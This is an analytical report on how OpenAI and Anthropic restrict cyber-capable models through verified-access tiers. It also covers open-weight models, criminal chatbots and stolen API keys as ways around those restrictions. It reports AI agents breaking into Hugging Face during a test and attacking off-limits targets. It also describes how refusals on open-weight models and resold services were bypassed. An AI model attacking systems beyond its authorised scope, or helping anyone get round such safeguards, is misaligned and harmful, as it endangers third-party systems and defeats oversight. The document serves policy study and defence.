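OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check can run before an unverified user sees a reply. If the reply passes, the user gets it after a delay; otherwise, the user may get only a notice. OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower request focused on a defensive result, but warns that rewording a request doesn't change what it allows. Anyone who thinks the block was a mistake can give the reply a thumbs-down or, if it keeps happening, write to support.

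Repeated flags lead to stronger measures. Some users of OpenAI's products have seen a notice about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" in their conversations. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), in April OpenAI could send all requests from a flagged user of Codex, its coding agent, to an older model until the user cleared the flags through verification or the penalty expired.

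OpenAI can suspend all access to a model for developers who build on it if their traffic looks suspicious. The suspension lasts seven days unless support lifts it sooner. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose agreement bars it from keeping their data, presumably because it can't examine their traffic later.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot that let approved users avoid most restrictions on cyber work, based on identity and trust. It was announced alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that restrictions meant for attackers had also slowed down defenders. Approved users still could not steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also promised $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

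The pilot changed how OpenAI's ordinary models treated a user. OpenAI then started training separate models for security work and released four in 2026, in April, June, August and November, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. In May, OpenAI put the models and its security tools under the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented this as a more open alternative to Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos. But when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the strongest Daybreak model, in June, only about 30 partners could use it at first, CyberMaterial reported.

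On August 10, OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for offensive work that the system's owner has authorised, such as penetration testing and exploit development, and adds access to models trained for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

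### What the 95% measures

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures from a test of how often the company's models answered requests for advanced security help at different access tiers.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
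| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The requests included combining several exploits, getting past login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI created the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of requests. The result is a completion rate, so it measures how often the model complied, not whether its help works.

The first two rows barely differ because Blue removes the automated checks around GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't change the model, which refuses nearly all of these requests by itself. A penetration tester with only Blue access would therefore gain almost nothing for this kind of work. The test concentrated on offensive techniques, so Blue may still help with the defensive ones it is meant for, where the automated checks may be the main obstacle.

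The 1.5% is also weak evidence of how Sol treats security questions in general. Sol fully answered 59% of the questions on Yang and colleagues' mixed panel, in which a third of the questions were plainly harmless.

GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses much less often than Sol but is not clearly more skilled. It did better on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. On ExploitBench, a harder test of the same skill, Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. Sol also scored higher at finding flaws in code and reporting them. OpenAI attributes this to the shorter reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes. So a customer who moves from Blue to Red mainly gets fewer refusals. Much of the skill is already in Sol, which anyone can use, and only Sol's refusals and the checks around it keep the public from using that skill.

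### High, Critical and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to rate how dangerous its models could be. The relevant levels are High and Critical. A model rated High removes a bottleneck that has limited how many cyberattacks people can carry out, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The Critical threshold is much higher. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. Or it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

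OpenAI had expected its models to reach the High level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave the same rating in July even to Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and in August to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

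In early August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating when it released the model in September. GPT-6 Cyber, which followed on November 5, is a version of Astra with extra training for vulnerability research, so a lower rating for it would have been hard to justify.

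The results OpenAI published with the new model also fit the definition fairly well. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. According to Shao, this was more than five times the number from a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The Linux exploits give full control of a machine to an attacker who already has ordinary access to it.

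A model can be rated Critical and still fail against some well-defended systems, because the definition only requires success against many of them. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. Riley also reports that the security company Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber stronger on most security tasks.

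A model can attack the wrong system even when the provider has vetted the customer. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most of the people with an AI agent strayed outside the permitted area. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher sets. To test this, it gave the model a difficult assignment and surrounded it with other services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, the rate fell to zero.

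This is a large improvement, but OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, so the model may behave better in similar situations than in others.

### Who can get into Daybreak

To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for a ChatGPT plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, and turns off password login. These requirements are sensible because a thief who took over a verified account would also get its looser safeguards. Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

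OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an outside firm, Persona, first verifies a company, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable. Red customers must use a single company-wide login system. For GPT-6 Cyber, which needs another approval, requests from a customer's own software must by default come from networks the customer has registered.

Approval doesn't loosen the safeguards on every model. The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, based on OpenAI's rules.

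| Model | Unverified | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
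| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

For most Blue users, the newest models behave as they do for someone who never applied. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's advanced security abilities first and that access through Blue would follow. In November, most Blue customers were still waiting for that access, while OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra to more organisations and individual researchers.

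In August, OpenAI offered no retry or appeal to individuals who failed verification, and its support staff couldn't overrule or explain a result. By contrast, an unverified developer whose access OpenAI suspends can ask support to reconsider. Also in August, OpenAI found a technical error in its checks and removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and emailed people about applying again, but it would judge them by its current requirements and didn't promise to restore their access.

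### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level, which covered several Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026, the company replaced that level with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
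| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations, one person for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

Every tier of Anthropic's programme includes recent Mythos models, so a lone researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. This is a change from April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI's programme normally gives the same researcher looser safeguards only on models older than its most capable one.

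The evidence requirements get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, individuals show a passport, driving licence or similar photo ID, sometimes take a live selfie, and describe their work. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that their accounts have basic protections. From December 15, those protections must include a phishing-resistant login method.

Red Team applicants must also carry out background checks on staff, control the devices they use and limit what those devices can connect to. Beyond that, an established testing firm needs only one proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's own testing team must provide more, including evidence of the company's security programme, the team leader's name, and certificates or published work. It must also confirm that someone with authority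 over the systems approves each test in advance.

That confirmation is about the closest Anthropic comes to solving the problem that a chatbot can't check a contract, but it is a general promise that the team makes once, and nobody at Anthropic checks it against each request. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and applicants must explain which work the Red Team tier doesn't allow.

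Everyone who administers an organisation's developer account counts towards the team's user limit. If a team exceeds its limit, the whole organisation loses its special access through that account until the number of users is back within the limit. Both upper tiers admit only people on the team that the organisation named in its application.

Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for their internal work. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock can't join, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated warnings.

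No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also bars any request with a stated malicious intent.

### Who decides and who is left out

Both companies make their own decisions about access and keep a lot of discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known security company will find that easier to demonstrate than an unknown researcher who has just found their first serious flaw.

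| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI, after Persona has verified a business | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier |
| Data retention | Customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep no data; GPT-6 Cyber then generally needs a separate safety process | Required, except for organisations with an exemption |
| Offensive work by individuals | Not open to applications | Not open to applications |
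| After a rejection | No retry or appeal in August 2026 | New application after seven days |
| Work for clients | Through the partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring and signed promises about use. Like Anthropic, it can look for suspicious requests, but it can't see whether a customer has permission for a particular target. Approved users in both programmes can still face refusals and blocks.

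Independent researchers who do offensive work are most clearly at a disadvantage. Some of them are bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws in other people's products. Anthropic lists bounty hunters as eligible for Defense Access, which lets them confirm a flaw, but it puts exploit development in the Red Team tier. A working exploit is often the best confirmation, so how much bounty hunters gain from the programme depends on how much exploit work Claude allows as confirmation in practice.

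Very small testing firms have a similar problem. Anthropic's special route for applicants without an accreditation or a credited discovery requires at least two certified testers, which excludes even experienced consultants who work alone. It also excludes firms in their first year. Firms that qualify must apply again before using their access for client work, which is nearly all of a testing firm's business.

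Identity checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. Anthropic accepts only an original, valid government document, so individuals without one can't join. Researchers who work under a pseudonym have to give the provider their real names. OpenAI's age limit keeps out talented teenagers, who are not rare in this field.

Cost also limits access. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that high costs and shifting rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. OpenAI has responded with subsidies, and by October its *Daybreak* page advertised $1 billion in credits for defenders, a hundred times what it promised in February. The credits pay for usage, but applicants still need approval.

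A company without its own access can hire a firm that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and NCC Group, which can use the models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access to them. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives only finished work that the security firm's staff have reviewed. This should help medium-sized companies most, as volunteers who maintain free software probably can't afford to hire a firm like Accenture.

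In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes a version of this complaint about open-source software, arguing that large companies with access can protect themselves while the independent maintainers whose code they depend on have to deal with everything that automated tools find. The complaint fits GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected organisations can use, but it fits Anthropic's programme less well, because an open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual and use Mythos to check a reported flaw. O'Shei also accepts that restricting the model is a practical response and gives defenders a head start.

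### The companies as gatekeepers

The broader objection is that two private companies now help decide who can do advanced security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies' success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now it also depends on access to models. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the providers sell a dangerous ability while keeping it from the public.

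Shao reports that OpenAI sees AI cybersecurity as an important way to sell more to businesses, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending in this market would nearly double in 2026, from $25.9 billion to $51.3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their own tools for finding flaws in code. A security company that applies for access may therefore be asking a competitor for permission, and neither programme has a rule against considering this when deciding on the application.

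OpenAI argues that verified access is better than either unrestricted release or confining cyber abilities to a small number of selected organisations, both of which it rejected in its cybersecurity action plan. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that defenders have a limited period in which to strengthen their systems before advanced offensive abilities become widely available, so the company wants to get its models to them quickly. On this view, a provider that knows who its customers are and can hold them responsible can safely help far more people than one that treats everybody as a possible attacker.

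This is a convincing argument against uniform refusal. On OpenAI's test, a Red customer gets answers to 95% of requests that would otherwise nearly all fail, and OpenAI could hardly offer the same to everyone. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask for the same exploit, and 100 of them are attackers. A check that accepts 80% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers would let the provider help 79,920 honest people and five attackers, instead of refusing everyone or helping all 100 attackers.

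But the same check raises the share of attackers among people who haven't passed it. That group now consists of 19,980 honest people and 95 attackers, so about one in 211 is an attacker, up from one in 1,000. The better the vetting works, the more reason a provider has to be strict with everyone who hasn't passed. Widening access for vetted users could therefore easily reduce it for honest researchers who can't pass because they have no company or no passport.

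The 5% in the example is also a guess, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for how many attackers get through. An identity check deters people with a career or a company to lose. It is weaker against a state that can set up a genuine business, and it doesn't stop a criminal who has stolen an approved user's login. A professional background doesn't prove good intentions either. One of the students in the Changsha espionage group had interned at a security company.

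The objection has weaknesses. Experts told Axios that companies don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, so exclusion from Red may do an ordinary business little harm. Applicants can also try other providers. Google's Fairwind scheme, for example, lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

The US government also influences who gets access. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later that month it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Many security professionals liked the government's intervention even less than selection by companies. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security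 research". Leaving the whole decision to officials would not obviously make it fairer or more open.

OpenAI's answer justifies vetting applicants, but not leaving every decision to a company that may compete with them. The companies could keep their programmes and still give up some of that control by publishing how many applicants they reject in each group, with typical reasons, and letting someone independent hear appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is better than the final refusals OpenAI was issuing in August, but in both cases the company that refused an applicant also decides whether to reconsider.

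## Open-weight models, criminal chatbots and stolen accounts

People whom OpenAI and Anthropic turn away can still get attack content in other ways. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, pay a criminal for a chatbot advertised as unrestricted, or use an account stolen from a paying customer. Some of these methods avoid more of the provider's protections than others.

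| How the attacker gets the model | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Account review and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open-weight model | Present at first, but removable | None, unless whoever hosts the model adds them | None by the developer |
| Buys a criminal chatbot that runs on a provider's model | Apply, though the seller tries to get round them | Apply | The provider sees only the seller's account, and a ban cuts off all the seller's customers |
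| Uses a stolen account | Apply | Apply | The attacker's requests appear under the owner's name, and a ban also hurts the owner |

A stolen account hides the user's identity, but the model and its classifiers still screen each request. The developer loses all control over which requests are answered only when people download the model and run it themselves.

### What Z.ai could and couldn't control

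In August 2026, Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights (the files that make up the model) for two weeks of further testing. During that time, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

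Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, report that Z.ai also had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, security teaching and authorised tests. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same protections, but someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the training, without the screening or monitoring.

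*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) explains that developers permanently lose control over access to a model when they release its weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require that control. Trained refusals stay in the released files, but people who have the files can often remove the refusals easily, and the developer can't recall the copies.

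*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week hold with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it gives defenders little time to prepare, because companies usually take longer than that to fix critical flaws, according to Verizon.

Z.ai justified publishing the weights by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few providers controlling them. These are largely the people verified access serves worst. Hugging Face also turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones wouldn't process its attack logs.

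### How open-weight models answered in 2026

Outside testers have found few refusals. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, mainly when the task involved taking software apart to see how it works, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body CAISI, is less categorical and calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

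In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past the newer model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted release, so it had an interest in this result. However, the result fits what the independent testers found with GLM-5.2.

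The comparison with Claude partly reflects the different ways the models are released, because Claude's safeguards include classifiers that Anthropic runs itself. The exact bypass rate also matters less for GLM-5.3 than it would for Fable 5, because people could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and removed the refusals even if it had resisted every attempt.

A model that never refuses may still leave out part of an answer, as the earlier GLM-5 sometimes did in Yang and colleagues' test. How much the rest helps an attacker depends on how capable the model is.

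### Six or seven months behind

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October 2026. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag seems to be longer in cyber than overall. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average overall gap since January at four months.

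In July, AISI had estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two ends of the July range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also matched these two models. AISI's other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck for reasons other than a lack of security skill.

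It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April. Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". But Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, leads to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's index combines results from different tests, while Fasano and colleagues were writing mainly about one skill, building complete exploits.

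Two other results suggest that GLM-5.3 was capable but unreliable. In tests by Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also inconvenience an attacker.

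The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June and is still available only to users Anthropic has approved, so the public got a comparable model about five months after it came out. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it.

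The price is also low. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. The size of these models is a bigger obstacle than the price. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers would therefore need to rent machines or use a company that hosts the model. Such a company could keep records and block requests, though nothing forces every host to do so.

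### WormGPT and its imitators

Criminal chatbots let buyers use a model without running it themselves. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale in 2023. SlashNext, an email security company, tested it that July and reported that it wrote a persuasive message pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. The seller said it was built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and trained further on material about malware. In August the journalist Brian Krebs traced the service to a programmer in Portugal. The seller closed it the same month and blamed the publicity.

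Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under it and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had instructed the models to ignore their usual limits. These chatbots could produce attack content, but buyers were mostly paying for a repackaged model.

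Repackaging existing models appears to be common. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services based on language models and identified eight underlying models. Some services used open-weight models without safeguards, while others sent requests to a provider's model and tried to get round its refusals. A provider that finds a seller sending it these requests can cut off the whole service. If the seller runs a downloaded model instead, only the police or the company hosting the service can shut it down.

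A repackaged product can still give a beginner real help. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a service called WormGPT 4 in November 2025. It cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and it wrote a ransom note and code for encrypting a victim's files. The test covered only a few requests, so it doesn't show that a buyer could carry out a whole extortion with the service.

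Some offers are scams. Kaspersky, another security company, found websites that pretended to sell access to WormGPT. Criminals who lose money this way are unlikely to go to the police, which makes them easier targets. Because some offers are fake, the number of advertisements is a poor measure of how many working products exist.

### Attacks on somebody else's account

According to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations in spring 2026 used stolen keys to run the campaign for a month. A key is a code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, which bills the customer for the software's requests. The activist's requests arrived mixed with those of the keys' real owners.

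According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and let the owner take the blame. The last is the most serious for account review, because a provider may be misled by what it knows about the owner, such as that it is a genuine software company with a long and harmless record. If the owner has verified access, the thief may also get looser safeguards.

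Affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal stole keys for several providers' models from a company that builds on them, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but failed. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers in all of these cases and never got into its own systems.

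Bans work poorly against stolen keys because disabling a key interrupts the owner's business, and an attacker with more keys can switch to another. Limiting what each key can do and having owners quickly report unusual bills would probably help more than another check on the owner's identity.

Access gained with stolen keys is also resold. In a civil case filed in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using Microsoft customers' stolen credentials to enter the Azure OpenAI service and selling access to others. The buyers mostly wanted forbidden images rather than attack material, but hackers could buy access the same way.

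A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking reseller group advertised cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that the group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. The customers may have included ordinary people looking for a discount as well as criminals. Anyone who bought attack help this way would have believed that it came from Claude, which is a good reason to be wary of criminals' claims about which model they use.

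### Whether refusals are pointless

For some requests, a refusal by Claude prevents almost nothing and mostly gets in the way of honest users, when a criminal can get the same material from another model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models have been able to write a decent phishing email for years, so a fraudster who gets a refusal loses little by switching.

Even then, not everyone switches. Someone who tries a scam on an impulse is much less likely to rent a server or pay a stranger on a criminal forum than to open ChatGPT. Nobody has measured how many people give up instead, but the share probably falls as more companies offer open-weight models through a simple website.

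The argument is weaker for the newest abilities. An attacker who wanted Mythos 5's skill in June but couldn't get approval had to wait until November for an open-weight model that did as well in AISI's tests. AISI describes such a gap as preparation time, because defenders with access to the stronger model can find and fix flaws first.

The delay helps defenders less if fixes reach users slowly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore find a flaw months before attackers and still lose the advantage in the days between publishing a fix and delivering it.

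Closed models may stay five or six months ahead indefinitely, but each delay still ends. Once the public has an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5, providers can't undo that with stricter rules. As open-weight models improve, a provider that keeps all its old blocks will refuse more and more requests that attackers can easily take elsewhere. Anthropic's rules on searching for flaws already partly allow for this.

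Because an attack has many steps, a small difference in ability at each step can become a large difference in how many attacks succeed. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A closed model that manages each step 95% of the time completes 60% of its attacks, while an open-weight model that manages 85% completes only 20%. If the open-weight model later reaches 95% and the closed one 99%, they complete 60% and 90%. The closed model would then succeed one and a half times as often as the open-weight model, down from three times. Unless failed attempts alert the victim, an attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying again, which is cheap at $42 per successful attack.

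Attackers' choices suggest that the alternatives weren't as good, at least until the summer of 2026. Otherwise, the Russian-speaking criminal would have had little reason to try so hard to get access to an unreleased Claude model. But a stolen key is attractive partly because it is free and hides the thief, and Anthropic sees only the attackers who chose Claude. The cases also end in August, around the time GLM-5.3 came out.

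Monitoring complicates the argument, because refusals may push attackers to downloaded models, which the provider can't monitor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could report on attackers, ban them and warn some of their victims because the attackers were using models that the companies monitored. Joshua Saxe makes a related point in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that private AI agents could help criminals with many tasks at once, while a restricted model like Mythos matters less to them.

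This isn't a good reason to help attackers so that they stay. An attacker can do a lot of damage while the provider investigates, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. A provider can also refuse the dangerous part of a job and still review the account. Many users keep trying after a refusal, as people did in RAND's trial, and each attempt gives the provider more evidence. But this will work less often as the alternatives improve. Case reports would then cover a smaller share of AI misuse, and a fall in banned accounts might mean only that attackers had left.

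A more optimistic version of the sceptics' case is that refusals, and their absence, matter less than people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in the autumn that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of new harm. Lambert expects attacks to increase faster, but without a sudden jump in risk, and points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits, for instance, work only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

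By the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert was less sure of the argument but mostly stood by it. The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders find and report flaws too. A month or two without a catastrophe doesn't settle it either, because victims may take a long time to notice a break-in. If Lambert is right, refusing to write an exploit prevents less damage than the exploit could theoretically cause, but that isn't a reason to stop refusing.

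Providers could give the requests they block to the best open-weight model every few months and check whether its answers work. This would give them better evidence than either side has now on whether blocking keeps help from attackers. If the answers don't work, the block still withholds something attackers can't easily get elsewhere; otherwise, it mostly slows the user down and gives the provider a chance to notice them.
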